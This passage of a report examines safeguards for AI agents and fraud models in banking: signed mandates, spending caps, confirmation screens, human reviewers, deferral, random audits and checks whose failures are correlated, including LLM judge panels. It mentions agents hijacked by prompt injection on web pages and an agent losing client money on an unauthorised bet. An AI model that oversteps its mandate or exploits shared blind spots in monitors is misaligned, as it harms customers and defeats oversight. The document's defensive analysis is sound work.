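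### Signed mandates and limited payment credentials

A signed mandate records what the customer allowed, such as buying one pair of running shoes for no more than £100 by Friday. The customer's device signs this instruction with a secret cryptographic key, and the payment firm checks the signature with a matching public key. If a hijacked agent changes £100 to £900, the signature no longer matches. Google's Agent Payment Protocol uses signed mandates, and more than 60 organisations, including Mastercard and PayPal, helped to develop it, according to Bansal and colleagues.

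The signature can't show whether the shop is real. The Green Sheet, a payments trade magazine, reports that the scam-detection service Ask Silver found sites posing as well-known British retailers among ChatGPT's shopping recommendations. An agent could spend £95 at one of them without breaking the mandate. A customer may also sign an instruction so vague that it permits a poor purchase.

Mandates are also useful in disputes. GLEIF (2026), the foundation behind a global system of company identifiers, says that existing law can determine who is responsible for an agent's payment, but that the parties need practical ways to prove what authority the agent had. Proving this becomes harder when one agent hires another. Gong argues that every economically important step has to stay within the original mandate, including steps carried out by outside data providers, wallet operators or other agents.

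A limited payment credential protects the customer's account more directly. The agent gets a code instead of the full card number, and the code works only at one shop, up to a set amount and for a short time. Someone who steals the code can do little with it elsewhere. But if the named shop is fake, it can still use the code to charge the customer up to that amount.

### Spending caps and confirmation

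A spending cap limits the loss whatever the cause. The payment firm should enforce it outside the language model, where no text on a web page can change it. A cap on each purchase isn't enough, because ten purchases of £99 would all pass a £100 limit and cost £990. A monthly cap of £200 would stop the third purchase. Criminals can still take small sums from many customers, as British card fraudsters increasingly do.

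Confirmation brings the customer back for unusual payments, such as a large one or the first to a new shop. Supervisors increasingly link the need for approval to an agent's level of autonomy. Asking is worthwhile when

P(bad payment) × share of bad payments the customer would stop × loss > cost of asking

If a bad payment would lose the customer £100 and interrupting them takes 50p worth of their time, the agent should ask the customer to confirm a payment when the risk that it is bad exceeds 0.5%. This assumes the customer would stop every bad payment. If they would approve half of the bad payments out of habit, the threshold rises to 1%.

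The confirmation screen needs to take the amount and payee from the payment itself. If the agent writes the summary, a malicious page that misleads the agent can also mislead the customer. Even an accurate screen won't help customers spot a fake shop if they don't know the real shop's web address.

### Compensation after a loss

Some agent errors will get through, and escrow and collateral are meant to limit the resulting losses. In *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports that researchers from Microsoft, Columbia University, Google DeepMind and two technology companies proposed a system called the Agentic Risk Standard in April 2026. For a job such as writing a report, where the customer risks little more than the fee, the agent provider's fee is held in escrow until someone verifies the work.

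Escrow is not enough when an agent needs the customer's money before it can do the job. In Lichtenberg's example, a customer asks an agent to convert $10,000 into Canadian dollars, and the agent loses it all on an unauthorised bet. Under the proposed standard, the provider would have to post collateral before it could access the money. An underwriter could also charge a premium and promise to repay the customer.

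This protection is limited by the money available to pay claims. If an agent loses $10,000, the provider has posted $4,000 and there is no underwriter, the customer could still lose $6,000. Someone also has to decide whether the agent failed. That is easy when the money has disappeared, but harder when the agent bought a reasonable product that the customer didn't like.

The researchers acknowledge that pricing the risk will be the main difficulty. Leaving aside running costs and profit, the premium must cover

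premium = P(total loss) × amount at risk

For the $10,000 job, the expected loss is $10 if the agent loses everything once in 1,000 jobs and $100 if it does so once in 100. A prompt-injection test gives only the chance that an attack succeeds. To set the premium, an underwriter also needs to know how often criminals attack, how much they take and how often the agent makes expensive mistakes without their help. Those frequencies will change as criminals learn which agents are easiest to rob, so the underwriter would have to keep revising the price.

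## What experiments show about human reviewers

People who check an automated system can do four jobs. Approvers decide whether each action goes ahead. Case reviewers decide only the cases that the system passes to them, such as payments with middling fraud scores. Auditors check a sample of past decisions, including ones that nobody doubted. Investigators look for new tactics and change the rules to stop them. Most experiments have tested approvers or case reviewers, so there is less evidence about auditors and investigators.

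### Approving every decision

Researchers usually test approval by showing people an AI's recommendation and leaving the final decision to them. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, nearly all of which used this design. On average, people with AI help did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

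The effect of combining people with AI depended on which performed better alone. The combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better than the AI, but adding a person reduced performance by 0.54 standard deviations when the AI was better. In one experiment in the review, the AI identified 73% of birds correctly, people 81%, and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust advice about it.

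Those experiments are now old, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the review found no overall effect in its studies from 2022 and 2023. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the review for generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, this time by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of people alone and AI alone. The margins of error in the two reviews overlap, so the larger loss in the second doesn't show that newer AI makes combinations worse.

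AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the figures for the 2026 review, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The review also excludes work that hasn't been peer-reviewed, so it probably contains little evidence about the newest models. Its most useful finding for a bank is that combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. This is a correlation across very different experiments, though, so dividing the work may not have caused the improvement.

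Some recent experiments are more encouraging. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) found that people working with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, solved more problems than GPT-4o alone. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people reviewing default judgments, which courts can issue when a defendant doesn't respond, were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and over 25% faster with an AI assistant than without one. That comparison doesn't show whether assisted reviewers would have done better than the assistant alone.

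A bank whose model already makes fewer errors than its staff should not assume that having staff approve every decision will reduce errors. It needs to compare the error rates of the model alone, the staff alone and the two together.

### Fraud analysts and explanations

The best test of fraud case reviewers comes from Carnegie Mellon University and Feedzai, a Portuguese company that makes fraud-detection software. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) gave three professional analysts real payments from a large online retailer. The retailer's model automatically approved 82% of payments and rejected 3%. The analysts reviewed payments that scored in between, 15% of which were fraudulent. They could approve a payment, decline it or escalate it to a senior colleague, who might contact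 the customer.

The researchers tested 500 payments in each condition. Some analysts' screens also listed the six features that had most affected the score, as identified by one of three popular explanation methods. As a check, the researchers tried fake explanations that listed random features or irrelevant ones, such as the seconds on the payment's timestamp.

| What analysts saw | Seconds per decision | Possible revenue lost | Frauds caught | Payments escalated |
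|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment details only | 79 | 9.5% | 49% | 5.9% |
| Details and score | 51 | 8.9% | 49% | 2.2% |
| Details, score and real explanation | 58 to 67 | 9.7% to 11.6% | 38% to 41% | 2.6% to 3.2% |
| Details, score and random features | 56 | 9.0% | 39% | 1.2% |
| Details, score and irrelevant features | 62 | 9.7% | 30% | 1.6% |

The score made analysts faster without significantly changing the revenue lost to wrong decisions. The explanations slowed them down again and brought no measurable benefit, though analysts said they felt more confident. Lost revenue was about the same with random features as with real explanations.

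The score saved an average of 28 seconds per payment, and about 22 of those seconds came from escalating fewer payments. The escalation rate fell from 5.9% to 2.2%, and the researchers added ten minutes for each escalation. They also assumed, without testing it, that senior analysts always reached the right answer.

Approving every payment in this group would have been right 85% of the time, compared with 82% for analysts who saw the score. But if fraudulent and honest payments had the same average value, approving them all would have lost about 13% of possible revenue by the study's measure. So the analysts' work was probably worthwhile, even though they caught only half the frauds.

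The study tested only three analysts, so its results may not apply to other teams. The analysts also saw the explanations after the other conditions, so practice or boredom could have affected their performance. An earlier experiment with the same analysts, *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), raised the share of fraud among the payments they reviewed to 50%. Showing them the score cut decision time from 60 to 45 seconds but reduced accuracy from 62% to 51%. They may have struggled because they were used to seeing mostly honest payments, so a bank should test its reviewers at the fraud rate they face in their work.

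### Loan officers who override a model

Loan officers can sometimes improve on a model if they override it selectively. *The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) reports a field experiment in which people and an algorithm evaluating loans together did better than either alone. Lu told ASU News (*Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, 2026) that the gains came from a fairly small number of corrections, often when the algorithm's stated reasons contradicted each other. Decisions got worse when evaluators disagreed with the algorithm too often. The main benefit was fewer wrongful refusals, without a significant rise in risky approvals.

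Lu and Zhang's *1 + 1 > 2?* also found that explanations helped evaluators at an Asian microloan company when the evaluators had plenty of information about the applicant. That differs from the fraud result, perhaps because a loan evaluator with a full file can check an explanation against it. But the two loan papers share authors and a similar design, so they may not be independent evidence.

A larger experiment gave people more freedom to adjust a model. Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, studied 428 firms that sold goods on credit and received recommended credit limits from a scoring company. Half, chosen at random, got a slider for changing the limits. The slider improved their customers' credit performance overall, but only because of customers that were private firms with no public accounts and no social media presence. For other borrowers, the model alone did just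 as well. When several lenders competed for a customer, firms with the slider took on more credit risk but won more sales.

In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) examined 18,490 loans at a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. An AI model recommends whether to lend and on what terms. One of 24 loan officers then talks to the applicant online for about half an hour and makes the decision. The average profit per loan was 13,153 yuan under the officers' decisions and an estimated 12,109 yuan under the AI's recommendations. The officers' changes made about 43% of loans less profitable.

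That average probably overstates how well the officers did. They approved 27% more credit per loan than the AI recommended, and loan size explains most of the differences in profit. The AI had also recommended refusing about 61% of these loans. Chen and colleagues had to estimate what the company would have earned by lending that money to other people, and assumed those loans would have carried the same risk of default. The results therefore don't show that the AI was wrong to recommend refusal.

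In the study, loan officers' overrides added more value when the officers had learned information the model lacked, such as whether a borrower's family would help with repayments. Overrides added less when the officers came from the same place as the borrower, had approved fewer loans than their colleagues, or were working at busy times.

Pay can distort reviewers' decisions too. *Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information* (Agarwal and Ben-David, 2014) reports an experiment at another bank in which rewarding loan officers for volume increased new loans by 31%, but the default rate rose by 24%. Paying fraud analysts by the number of alerts they close might cause similar problems.

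Keeping a person involved can have benefits besides accuracy. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) found that giving bankers the final say over AI investment advice didn't reduce its quality. Customers were more likely to follow the advice when a banker was involved, and were better off as a result.

### Why reviewers miss mistakes

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells in images of blood. When 10% of the images showed a cancerous cell, the students missed an average of 51.1% of these cells. They missed a smaller share when half the images showed one.

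Adding reviewers made this worse. If three people each have a probability *p* of being right and make independent judgments, the probability that the majority is right is

*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)

If three reviewers judge independently and each is right 80% of the time, their majority vote is right about 90% of the time, but if each is right 40% of the time, the vote is right only about 35% of the time. The average student missed more than half of the rare cells, so a majority vote among seven students missed even more.

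People miss rare targets partly because their attention wanders, which Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied in 60 people (*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*). Simple remedies often fail. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) describe earlier experiments in which making people wait before answering, or showing them which parts of an image they hadn't looked at, didn't solve the problem. When they added images with known targets in their own experiments, people found more of the real targets, but mainly those that resembled the added ones.

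These were visual tasks, so the percentages don't carry over to payments. The effect should still be worst for an approver who sees every payment, because almost all payments are legitimate. A case reviewer sees a much higher share of fraud, which is a good reason to let a model sort payments first.

People also defer to advice that is usually right, a tendency researchers call over-reliance or automation bias. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen in which people assessed defendants awaiting trial, with or without an algorithm's risk score. The score didn't make their decisions more accurate, because they anchored on it. In some conditions, it also widened racial disparities.

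Better AI can make this problem worse by giving people less reason to pay attention. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested this with 181 professional recruiters who reviewed 44 CVs, and those with a better AI put in less effort. A bank that improves its model may therefore get less effort from its reviewers, even if their instructions stay the same.

Reviewers' skills can also fade. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Ineliminable Anchor*, cite Lisanne Bainbridge's "irony of automation", in which operators get less practice but are left with the hardest cases. Researchers at the bank Santander (de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, 2026, *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory*) list preserving human competence among the controls that a bank using many agents needs, but they didn't test a way to preserve it.

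### Learning to defer

Instead of asking people to approve everything, a system can learn to defer, meaning that it passes on the cases where a person is likely to do better. Ignoring wages, it should send a case to a person when

expected cost of the person's errors < expected cost of the model's errors

When there are more such cases than reviewers can handle, the bank should start with those that save the most per minute of review.

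Suppose a bank has 20 hours of reviewer time a day and two kinds of doubtful payment. For simplicity, assume a miss costs the bank as much as a false alarm.

| | Card purchases | Large transfers |
|---|---|---|
| Cases a day | 200 | 100 |
| Cost of an error | £100 | £400 |
| Model's error rate | 10% | 9% |
| Reviewer's error rate | 4% | 5% |
| Saving per review | £6 | £16 |
| Time per review | 4 minutes | 20 minutes |
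| Saving per minute | £1.50 | £0.80 |

Reviewing a transfer saves more than reviewing a card purchase, but it takes so much longer that card purchases save more per minute. Reviewing all 200 card purchases takes 800 minutes and saves £1,200. The remaining 400 minutes are enough for 20 transfers, which save another £320. If the team started with transfers, it would finish only 60 and save £960 instead of £1,520. With 80 transfers still waiting, another hour of review would save £48, so hiring is worthwhile if an hour costs less than that.

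Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested deferral at Google DeepMind. An AI system and people recruited online checked whether 1,918 AI-written sentences were accurate. The AI was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of the people. The researchers ran the AI 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence by how often the runs agreed. They gave people the 280 sentences on which the AI's confidence was 62% or less. On those, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%, so using people's answers there raised accuracy across all the sentences from 87.7% to 89.3%.

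When people also saw the search results and quotations that the AI had found, overall accuracy rose to 91.3%. Showing the AI's verdict, confidence and explanation led people to rely on it too much. As people improved with practice, the evidence stopped helping, and the kinds of assistance that steered them more strongly toward an answer became harmful. A bank would therefore need to keep measuring its reviewers' error rates as well as its model's.

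Deferring cases to human reviewers helps only if they correctly decide some that the model gets wrong. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study in which people did this with medical diagnoses.

### When fraudsters move to trusted payments

A deferral rule relies on the model's estimate of its own errors. Suppose the bank's model gives phone top-ups a fraud probability of 0.1%. If a missed fraud costs £100, approving a top-up has an expected cost of only 10p, so the rule never sends one to a reviewer.

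Fraudsters then find out that top-ups get through, and the true share of fraud among them rises to 5%, so approving one now costs £5 on average. If a reviewer could settle nearly every case with a four-minute phone call, each minute would save about £1.25, more than a minute spent on transfers saves. But reviewers keep getting transfers under the rule until disputes arrive and the bank retrains its model, and the reviewers' own results could look excellent throughout that time.

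Reviewers can correct only the cases they see. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) makes the same point about public services, where oversight depends partly on which outputs the system sends to people. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026) proposes measuring the share of true cases among those the system releases without review. For a bank, this is the fraud rate among automatically approved payments, which the bank can't learn from the payments its reviewers see.

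### Random audits

The poor average results of human-AI combinations are a reason not to pay people to repeat a stronger model's work with the same information. Auditing is still useful, even if the auditor never overrules the model, because an auditor's main job is to find out how often the model is wrong.

The bank in the example could choose 100 top-ups at random each day and phone the cardholders. If 5% of top-ups are fraudulent, the sample has a 96% chance of containing at least two frauds. If the model's estimate of 0.1% is right, the chance is less than 1 in 200. Finding two frauds would therefore be strong evidence that the model's estimate is too low, and the bank could find them on the first day.

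The calls would take 400 minutes, which the team would otherwise spend on 20 transfers, so the audit would cost £320 a day in lost savings. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues considered random checks unrealistic for investigators who could handle only about 100 cards a day. A smaller or less frequent audit would cost less, but the warning would come later.

Random selection matters because it gives the bank labels that don't depend on the model's suspicions. The bank can still audit some groups more heavily if it records each payment's chance of selection. The estimated number of frauds in a group is then

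frauds found / share of payments audited

Five frauds in an audit of 1% of the group's payments would suggest about 500 in the whole group.

The sample that people review has to include payments that the system approved. *QUEST* (2021), a content-moderation study, describes sending people a sample of posts that a classifier has flagged. That kind of audit reveals false alarms but not misses. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026) shows that successful appeals against removed posts can prove that a platform made mistakes, but can't be used to estimate how often. For the same reason, a bank can't calculate its false-alarm rate from the customers who complain about a blocked card.

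Audits are much better at finding a sudden problem in one group than at measuring a low overall rate. At the European fraud rate for remote card payments, a random sample of 1,000 payments would contain fewer than one fraud on average. The accuracy of the labels also depends on how auditors check the payments. Someone who reads hundreds of honest payments on a screen is likely to miss the rare fraud among them, so the auditors in the example phone the cardholders.

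### Facts the model doesn't have

Phoning the customer can settle a case that rereading the record can't. For example, a cardholder and a thief might make payments with the same amount, shop, device and history. Li and colleagues prove more generally that if two cases leave the same record but have different right answers, no checker that reads only the record can get both right. Adding a second model that reads the same record wouldn't help. A call is less useful when a scammer has coached the customer.

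*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) reports that radiologists did no better on average when they saw an AI's predictions, but did better when they had information about the patient that the AI lacked. Local knowledge seems to help in mortgage lending too. The UCLA Anderson Review reports that local loan officers refused 3.6% of home-purchase applications and remote officers refused 5.6%, while the local officers' borrowers defaulted at similar or slightly lower rates.

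Of the jobs given to human reviewers, finding new tactics has the least experimental support. People do have clear advantages at it, since an investigator can notice an odd story on a call and write a blocking rule the same day, while a model needs labelled examples. Automated decisions can also get much worse when conditions change. *When Models Fail* (2025) found that automated underwriting of car loans deteriorated substantially during the Covid pandemic, as measured by later defaults.

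But a new tactic is extremely rare at first, and people are bad at finding extremely rare things. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* examined millions of searches in a smartphone game about airport security and found that players were very poor at detecting the rarest items. None of these studies tested whether investigators discover new fraud sooner than a regularly retrained model. A bank could test this by giving some randomly chosen investigators time each week to call customers about payments outside the usual queue. It could compare how soon each group found new tactics and how much fraud its new rules stopped.

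## What several layers of control add when their failures are linked

A human reviewer is usually one of several checks between a fraudster and the money. If two checks each miss 10% of attacks, it is tempting to multiply the rates and conclude that only 1% get past both. That is right only if the checks fail independently, so that an attack that beats one is no more likely than any other to beat the second. In general,

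P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

Suppose the first check misses 10% of attacks. If the second check misses half of those, the pair misses 5%. If both always miss the same attacks, the pair still misses 10% because the second check catches no additional attacks.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Engineers met this problem when they began to duplicate software in aircraft and railway signals. In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. This would be very reliable if the versions failed independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

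Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the answers with those of a reference program.

Most of the versions, 23 in all, were right more than 99.9% of the time, and six of those never failed. If the versions had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 of the million cases. They did so on 1,255, and on two of those cases eight versions failed at once.

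The common faults found in the first analysis all involved versions from both universities. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which isn't true once a computer rounds the numbers. More than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero.

Voting still helped. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that groups of three versions were on average about ten times as reliable as single versions, although some groups were worse than some single programs. Knight and Leveson concluded only that calculations based on independence could overstate the method's reliability, not that the method was useless. They also warned that a result from one small program might not apply to others.

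*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI in place of the students. Of 69 combinations of coding tool, model and programming language, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. On average, a single program failed on 387 cases, and a group of three programs that voted on the answer failed on 131. With independent failures, the groups would have averaged about 0.3.

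### Why some attacks beat every check

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A theoretical basis for the analysis of redundant software*, developed a model in which people can work entirely separately and still produce programs that fail together, because some cases are hard for everyone. In terms of fraud, let θ be the chance that a separately built check misses a particular attack. Even if two checks miss each particular attack independently, the share of all attacks that both miss is

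P(both miss) = (average θ)² + variance of θ

The pair's failure rate is the squared average, 1%, plus the variance, which measures how much difficulty differs between attacks. The variance can't be negative, so the pair fails more than 1% of the time unless every attack is equally hard.

Suppose half of all attacks use a stolen password on a new device (type A) and half use malware on the customer's own phone (type B). A bank's fraud score and its blocking rules both rely on device data, so each misses 2% of type A and 18% of type B, or 10% of all attacks. Both miss the same attack in 0.04% of type A cases and 3.24% of type B cases, or 1.64% overall. Of every 100 attacks that the fraud score misses, 90 are type B, which the rules also miss more often than type A.

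Attackers won't keep to an even mix once they find out which type works. If they all switch to type B, the pair misses 3.24%, about twice the rate the bank measured on past attacks. An average miss rate therefore overstates the protection against someone looking for a weakness that the checks share.

Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the model to checks deliberately built in different ways. The variance then becomes a covariance, which is negative if attacks that are hard for one check tend to be easy for the other. Suppose the bank replaces its rules with a check on the receiving account, which misses 18% of type A and 2% of type B. The new check is no better on average than the rules, but the pair now misses only 0.36% of each type, so attackers gain nothing by switching between types.

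| Check paired with the fraud score | Its average miss rate | Pair misses, type A | Pair misses, type B | Pair misses, even mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules using device data | 10% | 0.04% | 3.24% | 1.64% |
| Receiving-account check | 10% | 0.36% | 0.36% | 0.36% |
| Weaker account check (misses 25% of A, 5% of B) | 15% | 0.50% | 0.90% | 0.70% |

The last row shows why a bank shouldn't choose a second check by its average alone. The weaker account check misses 50% more attacks than the rules do, yet it leaves a much smaller joint weak spot. A very different check would still be worse than the rules if it missed most attacks of both types.

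These figures assume that the checks fail independently within each type. Littlewood and colleagues expect even a narrow class of cases to contain some that are hard for every check, so a real pair of checks would probably do worse. They also see no current way to justify assuming negative covariance in a real system without measuring it. Attackers may also invent a third type. If each check misses half of those attacks, a quarter would get through both even if the failures were independent.

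### How much extra AI reviewers add

A bank could ask several language models to review the same alert and take a vote. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested such a panel on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence supports or contradicts another. The nine models came from seven families. Kohli estimated how many independent votes they were worth with the formula

effective votes = number of models / (1 + (number of models − 1) × average correlation between their errors)

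The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, while fewer than one such question would be expected if their errors were independent. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best model. Human annotators often disagreed about these questions, so the exact figures may not carry over to fraud, where there is a factual answer even if the bank never learns it.

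Newer models also fail together. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026), all 67 models tested got the same 17 of 330 maths problems wrong. That is 5.2%, compared with 2.3% predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. A system that chose among the models' answers could therefore have scored at most 94.8%.

Chen also proved that correlations between pairs of checks don't determine how often all the checks fail together. Suppose there are four equally common attack types, and three checks each miss two of them completely. If the checks miss types 1 and 2, types 1 and 3, and types 1 and 4, any two of them share one blind spot, and all three miss type 1, so 25% of attacks get past every check. If the last check misses types 2 and 3 instead, any two still share one blind spot, but no attack gets past all three. Tests of each pair would give the same results in both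 cases.

Buying models from different developers is a common way to seek diversity. For two checks with miss rates p₁ and p₂ and a correlation of ρ between their misses,

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two checks each miss 10% of cases, the chance that both miss the same case is 1% + 9% × ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their misses. A correlation of only about 0.07 produces the 1.64% in the example.

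In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) applied this formula to 15 open-weight models, reading each model's verdict on true and false claims from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families cut the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly with another method of reading the verdicts. A bank would learn more from running two candidate models on the same past frauds and counting the ones both miss than from measuring their correlation.

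### What links failures in finance

Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, gives the example of an emergency cooling system with two pumps. If one fails to start, conditions are probably harsh, so the other is more likely to fail too. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one cause disables several layers. Littlewood cites estimates that when one part of a redundant hardware system fails, a shared cause disables the others 7% to 40% of the time.

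Payment checks that share data can fail together. Suppose two checks each miss 10% of attacks, and their misses are independent except when the supplier of their device data has an outage. The outage affects 2% of payments, and both checks approve all of those. Together the checks miss 2.98% of attacks, and about two-thirds of those misses come from the outage. Halving each check's ordinary miss rate only reduces the combined rate to 2.25%. An attacker who notices the outage can do far more damage by sending every attack while it lasts.

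Layers of control can also fail together because they rely on the same vendors or base models. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) warns that many institutions use the same providers of cloud computing, data and foundation models, so one failure could spread across the financial system. Even models from different developers can make similar errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 across 568 questions.

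A list of suppliers may not reveal that two checks are linked. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although neither company had announced a link between the models. More accurate models also tended to make more similar errors, so upgrading two checks can reduce how often each one misses a problem but increase the overlap among the remaining misses.

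Banks create some of these links themselves. If engineers train a second model on the first model's decisions, it learns to approve whatever the first approves. A perfect copy would score perfectly against those decisions but catch none of the first model's mistakes.

Reviewers who see a model's score before they decide may anchor on it. The Carnegie Mellon and Feedzai test doesn't show whether seeing the score led analysts to miss the same frauds as the model. A bank could have reviewers record a verdict on a random sample of cases before they see the score, then compare their mistakes with the model's.

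### Estimating what every check missed

When labels are late, a bank might try to estimate its misses from how much two checks overlap. Suppose the fraud score and the device rules run separately on every payment, 1,000 of which are attacks. Each catches 900, and they catch about 816 in common. If the checks were independent, the total number of attacks would be about

900 × 900 / 816 ≈ 992

Together, the checks found 984 different attacks, so the bank would conclude that eight or nine got past both, when the true number is 16. Gorbett and colleagues point out that most methods of estimating errors from agreement fail in this way when the errors are linked.

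One proposed test doesn't need labels or independence between the models. Each model judges two statements of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is larger than 72" and "61 is smaller than 72". If both models accept both statements, they must have made the same mistake. But the test can't detect a shared error when both models consistently give the same wrong answer. Depending on the method, it found between 5% and 78% of the shared errors. Comparing two fraud models' scores, as GAMER does, has the same limit, because two models that are wrong together don't disagree. Random audits of payments that every check approved are slower, but they can find shared errors whether or not the models' answers are consistent.

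### Controls that don't have to recognise the attack

Layers are less likely to share a weakness if they do different jobs.

| Job | Example | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent | Two-factor authentication | A scammer persuades the customer to approve the payment |
| Detect | Fraud score or investigator | The attack looks like an honest payment |
| Limit | Spending cap | The attacker takes many small sums or raises the cap |
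| Reverse | Recall of a transfer | The money has already left the receiving account |

A spending cap depends only on the amount, so it can work even when every detector fails. Suppose attackers make 1,000 type B attempts to steal £5,000 each. The fraud score and rules miss about 32, at a loss of £162,000. If something disables both checks, the loss is £5 million. A £500 cap on what can leave each account reduces those losses to £16,200 and £500,000.

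A cap on a customer's account, like a payment cap for an agent, has to cover the total over a period. Caps can block honest customers' large purchases, so banks let customers raise them. If the stolen password that opens the account can also raise the cap, a single theft defeats both layers. A waiting period before an increase takes effect would keep a stolen password from defeating both immediately.

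Reversal depends on someone noticing the loss in time. It differs from reimbursing the victim. The UK's scam rule, for example, mostly moved losses to the firms instead of getting the money back from the criminals.

*Context Is Not Authority* (2026) proposes a system for agents that checks whether an action is permitted separately from whether the agent's facts and forecasts are right. An agent could correctly predict that a share price will rise and still have no authority to buy the share. This layer doesn't depend on detecting a false forecast, but it won't stop a bad trade that the agent is permitted to make.

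### When every local check passes

A system can also fail while each of its controls does exactly what its designers intended. In a simulation by de la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues, 200 software components assessed loan applicants from two groups that were equally creditworthy. One group had thin credit files, so the estimates of its creditworthiness were less certain. Each component used the formula

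score = estimated creditworthiness − caution × uncertainty

Suppose the pass mark is 0.5 and two applicants both have an estimate of 0.7, with uncertainties of 0.30 and 0.65. If caution is 0.3, they score 0.61 and 0.505, and both get a loan. If caution rises to 0.5, they score 0.55 and 0.375, and the second applicant, who has a thin file, is refused.

Every component always passed the local check, which required it to treat applicants with the same score alike. But as the components became more cautious in response to a shared signal about loan losses, the gap between the two groups' approval rates grew from 5 to 41 percentage points. When the simulation included a monitor of the overall gap that could restrict the components and correct their decisions, the gap stayed at about 5 points.

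The size of the gap depends on the simulation's settings, which made caution rise steadily. The monitor could also measure the true gap without delay or error. The researchers present the result as an illustration of how this can happen, not an estimate of what happens at real banks. A lender could look for the same problem by comparing approval rates across its whole portfolio.

They also simulated components whose mix of permitted actions shifted before any of them began taking prohibited ones. A monitor that compared the overall mix with the expected one typically raised the alarm 65 steps before the violation, compared with 12 steps for one that counted only prohibited actions. The researchers had built the early shift into the simulation, so the advantage would disappear if an attacker went straight to the prohibited action.

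Other combinations of sound controls can be harmful. The stop-losses in Wang and Saxena's simulated stock market worked as designed but made the crashes worse. Permissions can also combine badly. If one agent is allowed to add payees and another is allowed to pay any existing payee, together they can send money to anyone.

Sometimes no single firm can see the whole system. *The Agentic Regulator* (2025) proposes, but does not test, four layers of oversight: controls beside each model, controls run by the firm, regulators' software that looks for patterns across firms, and independent auditors. The layers would still miss the same problems if the auditors and regulators relied on the same incomplete reports from firms.

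### The cost of another layer

Every check that can block a payment adds its own false alarms. In the earlier example, 2,000 of a million payments are frauds, a miss costs 95 and a false alarm costs 5. Suppose half the frauds are type A and half type B. Suppose also that each check shares the fraud score's weakness to type B and, independently of the other checks, wrongly flags 1% of honest payments.

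| The bank blocks a payment if | Attacks missed | Honest payments blocked | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its only check flags it | 200 | 9,980 | 68,900 |
| Either of two checks flags it | 33 | 19,860 | 102,400 |
| Both of two checks flag it | 367 | 100 | 35,400 |
| At least two of three checks flag it | 87 | 297 | 9,700 |

Adding a second check that can block payments on its own prevents 167 losses but raises the total cost by almost half. It would be worthwhile only if it wrongly flagged less than about 0.32% of the honest payments that the first check passed. Voting looks far better because it removes most of the false alarms.

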